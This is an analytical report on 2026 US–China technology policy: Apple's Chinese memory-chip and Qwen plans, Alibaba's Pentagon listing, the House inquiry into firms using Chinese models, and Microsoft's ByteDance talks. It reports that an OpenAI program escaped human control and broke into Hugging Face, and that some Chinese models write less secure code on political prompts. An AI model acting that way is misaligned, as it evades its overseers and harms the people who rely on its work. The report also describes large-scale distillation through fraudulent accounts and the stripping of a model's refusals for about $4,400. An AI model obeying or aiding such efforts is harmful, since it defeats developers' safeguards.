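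### Why Apple wanted Chinese memory chips

The senators were concerned about two Chinese companies, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). CXMT makes DRAM, the chips phones use for working memory, and YMTC is known for NAND flash, the chips phones use for storage.

Apple was interested in CXMT's DRAM because of a worldwide memory shortage. Memory makers had moved production towards chips for AI data centres, which left less for phones and computers. Prices rose by as much as 98 percent in the first quarter of 2026 from the previous quarter, according to Reuters figures cited in *美 의회 "쓰지마" 압박에도…애플은 中 CXMT D램 테스트 돌입* (박, 2026). Apple normally buys DRAM from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Another supplier would give it more chips and a stronger position in price negotiations.

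In July the *Financial Times* reported that Apple was testing CXMT's chips for devices sold in China. The tests included iPhones and MacBooks, and Apple was seeking White House approval to use the chips in products sold there, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Semafor's *Apple tests Chinese memory chips* (2026). Hess (2026), in *Apple, Micron's clash over CXMT puts White House in the middle*, described a broader plan, writing that Apple wanted the chips for devices sold anywhere outside the United States.

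It is unclear how much CXMT could have helped. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company's factories were already running at close to full capacity, with little left for new foreign customers.

### What the senators demanded

On 29 July 2026, four Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, wrote to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. They wanted Apple to commit to not using CXMT or YMTC memory in any product sold anywhere in the world, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks's *Sen. Banks, Democratic Leader Schumer, Colleagues Demand Apple Reject Chinese Military-Linked Chips* (2026).

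The full letter, published by the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer (2026), contains seven questions and a deadline of 21 August. The senators asked how far Apple's tests had gone and what technical information it had shared with the two companies. They asked whether Apple had sought more supply from American or allied manufacturers, and whether the Chinese chips relied on those manufacturers' patents. They also asked what data the chips or the suppliers' staff could collect.

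Their main argument was national security. Both companies are on the 1260H list. In 2022, the Commerce Department also put YMTC on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. Congress has barred federal agencies from buying products that contain either company's chips, starting in December 2027.

The senators also argued that Apple would harm American industry. They wrote that Apple's approval would encourage other buyers to follow at a time when memory makers were expanding in the United States. They compared the chips to steel, batteries and ships, where they said Chinese subsidies had pushed prices down until Western producers closed. They added that cheaper phones did not justify this risk, because CXMT sometimes charged more than its competitors.

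Several of the senators had local interests at stake. Micron is based in Idaho and plans to spend $250 billion on projects there and in New York and Virginia, while SK Hynix plans to invest about $4 billion in an Indiana plant, according to Bloomberg's *Senators Warn Apple not to Buy Memory from Chinese Companies* (2026). Banks represents Indiana, Schumer represents New York, and both of Idaho's senators signed. The headline of a press release from the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer mentions central New York's growing memory industry. These interests help explain why the issue brought the two parties together, though they do not make the security argument wrong.

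The senators also had a precedent from 2022, when Apple considered buying YMTC's flash memory for iPhones. ITPro's *US lawmakers warn Apple against using Chinese chips in next iPhone* reported that Schumer and three other senators, including the two leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, asked the director of national intelligence to review the risks publicly. Apple dropped the plan. MacRumors' *Senators Demand Apple Commit to Not Buying Chinese Memory Chips* (2026) reported that Schumer had since been pushing for the Commerce Department to add CXMT to the Entity List, which Apple was trying to prevent.

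### What Apple answered

Apple did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about the letter. On a recent earnings call, Cook had said Apple was looking at all options for its memory supply, but he did not name CXMT. Apple does not appear to have published a reply by the deadline or since, though it may have answered the senators privately. Cook stepped down as chief executive at the end of August, so a later decision would have fallen to his successor.

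The Trump administration sided with the senators, at least in public. According to *팀 쿡 퇴임 앞두고 '中 메모리' 시험대…애플, 21일 답변해야* (박, 2026), Lutnick said in August that great American companies should not be using Chinese memory and should find another solution. Apple had been lobbying senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, while Micron's executives lobbied against the purchase.

Despite Lutnick's opposition, no rule stops Apple from buying the chips off the shelf, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips*. Under US export controls, however, Apple would need a licence to give controlled technical information to an advanced chip factory in China, Bloomberg reported, and the Commerce Department would refuse most such requests. Apple could therefore buy a standard chip more easily than one that CXMT had adapted for the iPhone.

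It is not publicly known whether Apple bought any of the chips or gave up the plan.

### How a memory chip differs from a chatbot

The senators did not trust Apple to keep the chips in China. They wrote that once Apple had approved a part for production, using it worldwide would be "a single procurement decision away". This is plausible because Apple sells very similar iPhones in different countries and often uses several suppliers for the same part. The shortage would also give Apple a reason to use the chips wherever it could, and buyers would be unlikely to notice. The coming federal purchasing ban gives Apple a reason to keep the chips out of phones sold in the US, but not out of those sold in Europe or India.

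Qwen is tied more closely to the Chinese market. Apple needs it there because ChatGPT is unavailable, and the service requires Chinese registration. Apple could in principle offer Qwen elsewhere through a software update, which would be easier than changing a component, but it would have little reason to because it already offers ChatGPT and Google-based models in those markets. Apple also could not make the change unnoticed, because customers would see Qwen's name in the settings.

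Micron competes directly with CXMT and could lose Apple orders to it, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lose little when Chinese iPhone users turn on Qwen, because none of them officially offers its chatbot in mainland China. No American competitor therefore has an obvious reason to lobby against the Apple–Alibaba deal.

Some of the senators' arguments would apply to Alibaba too. They wrote that CXMT would gain revenue and reputation wherever Apple sold the finished phones, and Alibaba can gain prestige from a service offered only in China. Alibaba is also on the Pentagon list that the senators cited against the chipmakers.

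Qwen poses greater privacy and censorship risks than a memory chip, though mainly for people in China. Those were two of the three concerns officials had in 2025. DRAM handles almost everything a phone processes, so the senators had grounds to ask about data, but a memory chip has no internet connection of its own. Qwen receives users' questions and documents on Alibaba's servers, where they are subject to Chinese law, and it refuses to answer questions on political topics or slants its answers.

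## The US government's case against Alibaba

Alibaba has been on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies since 8 June 2026, and it is suing to be removed. *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that on 26 October a federal judge suspended one consequence of the listing, a rule that had made the company lose its Washington lobbyists. Alibaba stayed on the list, and there is no sign of a later ruling on the listing itself. The Pentagon listed Baidu on the same day as Alibaba, so both of Apple's Chinese AI suppliers are on the list.

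The listing does not bar Apple from working with either company. The White House has separately accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military against American targets, and Anthropic has accused it of copying Claude's abilities.

### The White House memo of November 2025

The White House made the most serious allegation in a national security memo that the *Financial Times* described in mid-November 2025. According to the memo, Alibaba provided technical support for Chinese military "operations" against targets in the United States. It also allegedly gave the Chinese government and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) access to customers' IP addresses, Wi-Fi information and payment records, and to "different AI-related services" (quoted in Trivium China, *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA*, 2025).

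The memo contained declassified top-secret intelligence, according to Free Malaysia Today's *White House says Alibaba helping Chinese military target US, FT reports* (2025). But Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) noted that the memo did not specify what the military was targeting, and the *Financial Times* could not verify the claims. The White House and the CIA declined to comment.

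Alibaba told the news agency AFP that "the assertions and innuendos in the article are completely false", TRT World reported. The company also called the leak of the memo a malicious attempt to undermine President Trump's trade deal with China. The memo was dated 1 November, two days after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed to a one-year truce, according to Laffaz's *White House Memo Says Alibaba Aided Chinese Military Targeting the US*. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the allegations "a complete distortion of facts".

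Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, treated the report as confirmation of a point he had made before. He argued that Alibaba "has no choice but to give up sensitive data" to the Communist Party, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025). His argument concerns what Chinese law allows the state to demand of any company in China. The memo went further by describing what Alibaba had actually done.

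The public evidence for those claims is very weak. It consists of a newspaper's account of a leaked document, with no named operation, date or victim that an outsider could check. The White House may well know more than it has released, since intelligence agencies often withhold evidence to protect sources. The phrase about AI services could mean that the PLA rents Qwen from Alibaba's cloud business as other customers do, or that Alibaba builds tools for military use, which would be much more serious.

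### How Alibaba came to be on the Pentagon's list

Before the White House wrote the memo, the Pentagon had already concluded that Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD should go on the 1260H list. Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, told the heads of the armed services committees in Congress of this conclusion on 7 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025). The trade truce followed about three weeks later, and the Pentagon did not publish a new list that year.

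On 13 February 2026, the US government published a list of companies it said were aiding China's military, including Alibaba, then withdrew it within minutes without giving a reason. Trump was expected to visit Beijing in April. Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) reported that the reversal left analysts wondering what the administration intended.

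The final version came out on 8 June, a few weeks after Trump and Xi met in Beijing. It added 65 companies and subsidiaries, bringing the total to 188. According to *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a note from the American law firm WilmerHale, the main difference from the withdrawn February version was that the new list kept the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, which the Pentagon had apparently removed from the earlier one.

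Diplomacy is one plausible reason for the delay, because the Pentagon's conclusion about Alibaba stayed the same from October to June while the dates of the talks changed. But the February withdrawal may have had little to do with Alibaba. If someone in the government objected to removing the two chipmakers, the Pentagon would have had to withdraw the whole list to put them back.

China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to defend Chinese companies. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) reports that Beijing announced sanctions on ten American military-related companies on 22 June. The sanctions may have been a response to the list, but the two governments had other disputes at the time.

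### The Pentagon's stated reasons

The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) contains two sentences about Alibaba. In the first, the Pentagon says Alibaba is "indirectly affiliated" with the commission that supervises China's state-owned companies. In the second, it calls Alibaba a contributor to military-civil fusion because of its affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The entry for Baidu gives the same reasons.

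The same ministry licensed Apple's iPhones for Chinese networks. It oversees China's technology and industrial policy, so every large technology company deals with it. An affiliation could be anything from a seat on a standards committee to a defence research contract, and the Pentagon did not say in the notice which kind it had found.

The Pentagon can list a company that does business in the United States if the company either has sufficient ties to the Chinese military or contributes to military-civil fusion, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). Affiliation with the ministry can count as such a contribution, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Alibaba had sold anything to the PLA.

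The notice gives stronger reasons for listing some other companies. The Pentagon links the screen maker BOE to the PLA itself, and the security software company Qihoo 360 to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The notice makes no such claim about Alibaba and repeats none of the allegations in the White House memo, so the listing is poor support for the claim that Alibaba helped to target the United States. The published case for listing Alibaba is also thin, because the Pentagon asserts two affiliations without describing either.

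### Alibaba's lawsuit

Alibaba sued the Defense Department in a federal court in California on 23 June. It argues that the Pentagon had no proper basis for its decision and denied the company due process, that the law is unconstitutionally vague, and that the lobbying rule violates its freedom of speech, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted a spokesperson calling the decision "arbitrary and capricious" in *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026).

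Alibaba said in its complaint that no member of its board had any military affiliation. It described its products as built for retail, logistics and business computing, "not weapons, defense, or intelligence" (quoted in Daily Sabah, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*). This only partly answers the Pentagon, whose stated reasons concern links to government bodies, not weapons. An army can also use cloud computing and language models built for retailers.

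The lobbying rule did the most immediate damage. It bars the Pentagon from working with any company whose lobbyists also represent a firm on the list, so lobbyists had to choose between Alibaba and the defence contractors. All of Alibaba's more than two dozen registered lobbyists dropped the company, according to *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to DoD blacklist* (O'Keeffe, 2026). In July the Pentagon agreed to a temporary exemption while Judge Eumi Lee considered the rule, but maintained that the rule was constitutional. Her October injunction extended that protection.

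The injunction covers only lobbying, so rulings in other companies' cases are a better guide to whether Alibaba will get off the list. In June WilmerHale noted that the Pentagon had so far defended its listings successfully, because courts generally defer to federal agencies. But in August an appeals court found merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that unclassified records did not show that the company contributed to China's defence industry, and told the lower court to reconsider. That month another judge temporarily blocked the listing of the pharmaceutical services company WuXi AppTec, Baptista and Chen reported.

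These rulings should help Alibaba if the Pentagon has little evidence beyond the two affiliations in the notice. On 30 July the Pentagon told the court it had produced the administrative record, the documents on which it based its decision, which may contain more detailed evidence.

### What the 1260H list does

When Congress created the list in 2021, a listing mainly harmed a company's reputation. Congress later added purchasing restrictions. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing, renewing or extending contracts with listed companies or businesses they control. From 30 June 2027 it may not buy goods or services that include anything a listed company produced or developed, with an exception for components inside other products. Other rules restrict the Pentagon's purchases of AI applications linked to listed companies.

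All of these rules limit what the Pentagon buys and from whom. Private American companies remain free to buy from Alibaba, sell to it and develop products with it. Tang (2026) noted in *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD* that a listed company can still do business in the United States. In *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026), Cleary Trade Watch expected the direct contracting ban to have little immediate effect, given the kinds of companies on the list.

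The damage to Alibaba's reputation is harder to measure. Alibaba told the court that it was losing supporters in the United States and depended on the trust of its American partners. Even if a partnership is legal, a company in Apple's position has to consider how customers and Congress will react to a partner that the Pentagon associates with China's military.

A listing can also lead to harsher measures. Under a law passed for the 2026 financial year, the president has two years to report to Congress on whether any company on the 1260H list belongs on a separate Treasury list of companies whose shares Americans may not trade. Being added to the Treasury list would seriously hurt Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, but it would not stop Apple from using Qwen.

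### How the Entity List differs

Suppliers usually need a licence to provide firms on the Commerce Department's Entity List with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and the department often refuses. The rules can also apply to foreign sellers if their products contain enough American technology or depend on it in certain ways. Alibaba does not appear to be on the list.

After the Commerce Department added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, Google stopped supplying its apps and services for new Huawei phones, which made the phones much less attractive outside China. A 1260H listing alone does not have this effect.

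The Entity List does not generally prohibit Americans from buying from a listed company. This is relevant to Qwen because Alibaba supplies the model and Apple receives the answers.

### Whether either list would stop Apple

| Activity | 1260H list, which includes Alibaba | Entity List, if Commerce added Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Offering Qwen on iPhones in China | Allowed | Not banned outright, but Apple could need licences for software or technical information it gives Alibaba |
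| Training a model with Alibaba's help | Allowed | Apple could need licences for code, methods or model parameters it shares |
| Selling the Pentagon a product that includes Qwen | Restricted, with a wider ban from June 2027 | Not directly covered |

Apple can therefore offer Qwen in China under the current rules. The Pentagon has no obvious reason to buy iPhones made for Chinese customers, and phones sold in the United States do not offer Qwen. The legal position would be less clear if Apple put the model that Alibaba reportedly helped to train into products for the American government, because the 2027 ban covers goods that a listed company "developed", and lawyers could argue over whether help with training counts.

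An Entity List entry would create more difficulty. A Chinese user's question to Qwen would not normally count as controlled technology, but Apple's engineers presumably have to give Alibaba unpublished software and specifications to make Siri work with its servers, and they would need a licence to share much of that material. Joint training would be riskier still if Apple shared its own code or methods. Apple would have to transfer little American technology if Alibaba only provided computing power and Chinese text.

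Some restrictions apply whether or not a company is on a list. For example, export rules require Americans to get a licence before knowingly supporting Chinese military intelligence. An assistant that rewrites emails bears little resemblance to such work. But if the government gave Apple solid evidence for the claims in the White House memo, Apple would find it harder to argue that it did not know how Alibaba might use any technology it received.

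### The accusation that Alibaba copied Claude

The distillation charge against Alibaba comes from Anthropic, not the US government. Anthropic first made such accusations in February 2026, against three other Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers.

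Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes networks of false accounts that spread requests across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds. Anthropic reports that it caught MiniMax while the copying was under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

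Anthropic named Alibaba four months later, in a letter dated 10 June to US senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. It claimed that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. This was the largest known campaign of its kind against the company, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that Anthropic also made the accusation to White House officials.

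The figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day over the six and a half weeks. A busy programmer could use Claude that much, so the volume on any one account would prove little. Anthropic's case depends on how it linked the accounts to one another and then to Alibaba. The resellers make the link to Alibaba harder to establish, because one reseller can serve many customers.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the account records or explained how it identified Alibaba. But its claim includes dates and numbers and is more specific than the White House memo, and the company can see the traffic on its own service. Anthropic also has an interest in making the accusation, since Alibaba is a competitor and Anthropic has long argued for tighter controls on China. The public evidence that someone ran a large campaign is moderate, and the evidence that Alibaba directed it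 is weaker. There is no published proof that Alibaba trained a released Qwen model on the answers.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and it had not answered the *Global Times* by 25 June. No later reply from the company is known, and Beijing does not seem to have officially answered this charge. The closest thing to a Chinese rebuttal came from Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian said that distillation was a common technique and that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress. Distillation is common, and developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but that point does not address Anthropic's complaint, which is about false accounts and forbidden access.

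Even if Anthropic is right, the US government may be able to do little under existing export rules, which do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale (Osmonbekov, 2026). Anthropic can close accounts that break its terms, and it has asked the government for help. The charge is also awkward for Apple, because if Alibaba did train Qwen on Claude's answers, Chinese iPhone users could be getting some of the abilities of an American model that its maker refuses to sell in China.

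## The House investigation of American firms that use Chinese models

The House Select Committee on China has not publicly challenged Apple's deal with Alibaba since the July registration, but it spent much of 2026 investigating another American company that uses Qwen. On 29 April, its chairman, John Moolenaar, and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, opened a joint inquiry into American companies that build on Chinese AI models. They published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November.

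The committees studied Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. Neither the committees' announcements nor the press coverage of their report mentions Apple's deal with Alibaba, so any reference to it in the 50-page report is likely minor.

### What the committees asked for

The chairmen began by writing to Airbnb, the home rental company, and Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor. Airbnb had said publicly that it preferred Qwen to American models because Qwen was "fast and cheap", and the chairmen asked how much the company relied on it for customer service, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). They asked Anysphere about Composer 2, which the company had reportedly built on a model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer accused of distillation.

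In one of these first letters, the chairmen told Airbnb that American firms were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) says the two companies' decisions "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day".

The chairmen had softened their tone by late July, when they wrote to the food delivery company DoorDash to request documents on how it tested and used Chinese models. They acknowledged that these models could be cheaper and easier to customise, and could free companies from depending on a few American suppliers. They proposed "appropriately tailored safeguards" for sensitive uses, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). By then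 they had also held what they called productive discussions with Airbnb and Anysphere.

### How the three companies use Chinese models

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on a US-based provider's servers. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

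DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. It had put 25 families of Chinese models to "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and running costs. That threshold is low for a large company, since 25 families at the minimum would total only $125,000. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

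Anysphere's customers were less likely to know that they were using Chinese technology. The company sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned that it was built on Moonshot's model only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

CNBC noted in an article quoted on Slashdot that private American companies are free to use Chinese models, although some government departments ban them. Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 pages of the report and found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law.

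### What happens to the data

Once Airbnb has downloaded a copy of Qwen, it can train the model further on its own support records and run it without any connection to Alibaba, so guests' messages need not go to China. The committees accept that user data is much less likely to go directly to China if the models run on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had not paid one.

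A Chinese open-weight model can give a company more control over its data than a closed American one, because the company can choose which servers run the model. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* points out that users of a closed model send their data to its provider.

Running a model on servers the company chooses does not remove what the developer trained into it. In Frank's tests, small open-weight Qwen models showed a strong political slant even without Alibaba's service or filters. The slant matters little when a model summarises a complaint about a broken boiler, but it could matter if a guest asks about a flat in Taipei. Airbnb can test for such problems and retrain its version, though subtle ones are easy to miss.

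### How widely American companies use the models

The committees' first finding is that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, though much of this use is hard to track. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading online library of open models over the preceding year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a developer may delete a model after trying it for an hour, while a company can serve millions of customers from one copy. Spending is also a poor measure, because the models are usually free.

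The second finding is that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. In the ranking the committees used, the top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. The committees concluded that the United States lacks an open-weight competitor with the price and performance the market wants. This is the best supported of the five findings because it matches what the companies told investigators and what their critics and defenders say.

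### The September advisory on distillation

The third finding is that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on abilities taken from American models. The committees relied partly on *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued on 8 September.

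The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American models. They wrote that the Chinese government probably knew about this. The companies allegedly got around bans on Chinese customers by buying access through intermediaries known as "transfer stations". To save money, they allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

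The advisory gave US government backing to a charge that Anthropic had made against Alibaba in June. The agencies said Alibaba had distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen's programming, image creation and customer service dialogue. Anthropic's complaint concerned April to June 2026, so the advisory described an earlier campaign. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, though it is unclear whether it runs a version that Alibaba trained after the alleged copying.

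*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) called the detail on each company unusually specific, but some of it is inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have carelessly combined several campaigns, which would not make the main charge false. The passage on Alibaba names models and skills but gives no number of requests or accounts, so outsiders cannot check it.

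The agencies' three immediate recommendations were for American AI developers, not for companies that use Chinese models. They advised developers to look for suspicious accounts, share information with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers.

The committees also criticised American companies for openly helping Chinese developers. They cited a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms, which prepare training examples, earn about $500 million a year from Chinese AI laboratories. The committees did not present this figure as confirmed.

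### Dependence on Chinese developers

The fourth finding is that Beijing promotes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen cite an order from China's State Council to build an open-source AI system with "international influence". They write that state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers withstand heavy losses. Some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which the chairmen see as a sign that developers have begun to seek payment.

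The chairmen compare American firms' use of Chinese models to the case of Huawei, whose cheap network equipment American carriers kept buying after a House committee warned against it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. The chairmen argue that an AI model is harder to remove than network equipment because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

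The comparison is weaker for a model that a company has already downloaded. Network equipment needs spare parts and maintenance, but a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer changes the terms for newer versions. A company could still fall behind if it lost access to new versions. The chairmen write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people have predicted a Chinese crackdown on open-weight models since January 2025, and developers have kept releasing them.

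DoorDash's evidence suggests that the danger varies greatly by use. Beijing gains hardly any leverage from a model that DoorDash can replace almost immediately, but losing one that takes six months to replace could cause real disruption. The committees' idea of dependence fits the second case much better.

### Security risks

Fifth, the committees found that the risks are growing as Chinese models improve. They cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This matters to Cursor's customers, who might not notice a small flaw in a long program.

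The committees also discuss the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.AI). Testers found that it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Someone with the model's weights could cut its refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. Stopping Airbnb or DoorDash from using Chinese AI would not prevent this, because attackers can do it whether or not American companies use the model.

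The committees' evidence from Chinese military tenders has the same problem. One tender, in July, required DeepSeek for a cyber training facility, and another called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The committees said that major American companies used some of the same model families. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so this shared use is not evidence that DoorDash helps the Chinese military.

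### What the committees recommend

The report makes 12 recommendations, in five groups:

- **American alternatives:** a national effort to develop open-weight models that can compete with Chinese ones.
- **Disclosure:** a standard for tracing where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product.
- **Defence:** more sharing of information about threats.
- **Penalties:** costs for developers that copy American models illicitly.
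- **Lasting rules:** work with allies and longer-term policy.

The chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Agencies could grant waivers in narrow cases. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also lists systematic testing of Chinese models among the recommendations. Neither account describes a proposal to ban all use of Chinese models by private companies.

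The recommendations have no legal force by themselves. Congress was already considering a bill in September 2026 to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill would inform buyers about Chinese models without banning them.

The proposed federal limits would go further than the Pentagon's existing purchasing rules because they would cover other agencies and Chinese developers that are not on the 1260H list. They would still have little effect on Apple in China, where its customers do not use Qwen for federal work or to run American infrastructure such as power grids. Apple could keep offering Qwen there unless Congress wrote the limits to exclude every contractor that uses a Chinese model anywhere.

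Penalties for distillation are more likely to affect Apple. If the government used the advisory to justify putting Alibaba on the Entity List, Apple could need export licences to keep working with it. Disclosure rules could also matter if Apple ever sold US customers the model that Alibaba reportedly helped to train. Apple might then have to disclose Alibaba's part in a model that carries Apple's name, much as Anysphere would have to disclose Moonshot's part in Composer 2.

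### The case against blocking Chinese models

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the best-known argument against a ban on Chinese models in a *Financial Times* interview published on 28 July. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta's Zuckerberg Warns Against Curbs on Chinese AI Models* (2026), he said a ban would not be "an effective solution" and that American companies should systematically find and remove whatever holds them back. *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a group of start-ups had also urged President Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight models.

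Zuckerberg also warned that leading American laboratories could shape regulation to hold back domestic competitors. As an example, he cited a recent incident in which an OpenAI program escaped human control and broke into the start-up Hugging Face. He said Hugging Face had to repair its security flaws with an open-source model because access to closed frontier models was restricted, according to IT之家's *Meta CEO扎克伯格：美国不应靠封禁中国AI模型来“取得领先”* (2026).

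This example supports having good open models, but not necessarily Chinese ones. Zuckerberg also has a commercial interest in the argument, because Meta competes with OpenAI and Anthropic and has long promoted open models. But he makes a good point that a ban would raise costs for American companies without giving them a better alternative, and the committees' own second finding is that none exists. The chairmen seem to have partly accepted this, since they put building American models first and limited their proposed prohibitions to government work and critical infrastructure.

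Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, took the opposing view, telling Smalley that companies will always neglect security to save money at the start. That is a reasonable argument for rules, because a security failure would also harm Airbnb's customers, but it applies equally to a badly protected American model.

The Chinese reply came on 2 August, before the report. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, cited Chinese industry experts who called the letter largely political and warned that such actions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The chairmen had conceded much the same point about costs to DoorDash two days earlier. The experts' wider claim that Washington fears losing its technological dominance does not address the allegations of copying or insecure code.

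### Microsoft's talks with ByteDance

Two days before the report came out, Moolenaar objected to a proposed deal to supply American AI to a Chinese company. Microsoft was in advanced talks to sell ByteDance, TikTok's owner, about $500 million more in cloud services, mainly so that ByteDance could use OpenAI's models, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*.

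OpenAI refuses to serve most Chinese companies. But Microsoft has the right to resell OpenAI's models through its cloud business and does not apply the same restrictions, as *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) explains. In *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同*, 吕 (2026) reported that ByteDance was already spending nearly $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, and that Microsoft believed ByteDance mainly used the models for tasks such as software development. The new $500 million deal was not complete.

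Moolenaar called it "unacceptable" for a company with important Pentagon contracts to supply ByteDance, which he said worked closely with the Communist Party. His committee, the House Select Committee on China, said it had asked Microsoft for a bipartisan briefing. He cited no law that would forbid the sale.

OpenAI had complained to Microsoft that Chinese companies were distilling its models. These reports contain no public allegation that ByteDance did so, and it is not among the six companies named in the September advisory. But a large customer receives many answers and could break the terms by using them for training. Microsoft can monitor ByteDance's use more easily than OpenAI can monitor a hidden reseller, so a direct sale may be less risky than the trade in false accounts. The sale would still give ByteDance better tools for writing software, including for its own AI.

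### How these deals differ from Apple's

| | Airbnb and Alibaba | Microsoft and ByteDance | Apple and Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | A US-based provider, for Airbnb | Microsoft | Alibaba |
| Who uses it | Airbnb's guests, hosts and support staff | ByteDance | iPhone users in China |
| What the Chinese company gets | Wider use of Qwen, but no payment and no need for user data | Answers from leading American models | User requests, prestige and perhaps payment |
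| Lawmakers' main concern | American dependence on Chinese AI | American help for China's AI industry | Data, censorship and help for Alibaba, when officials questioned Apple in 2025 |

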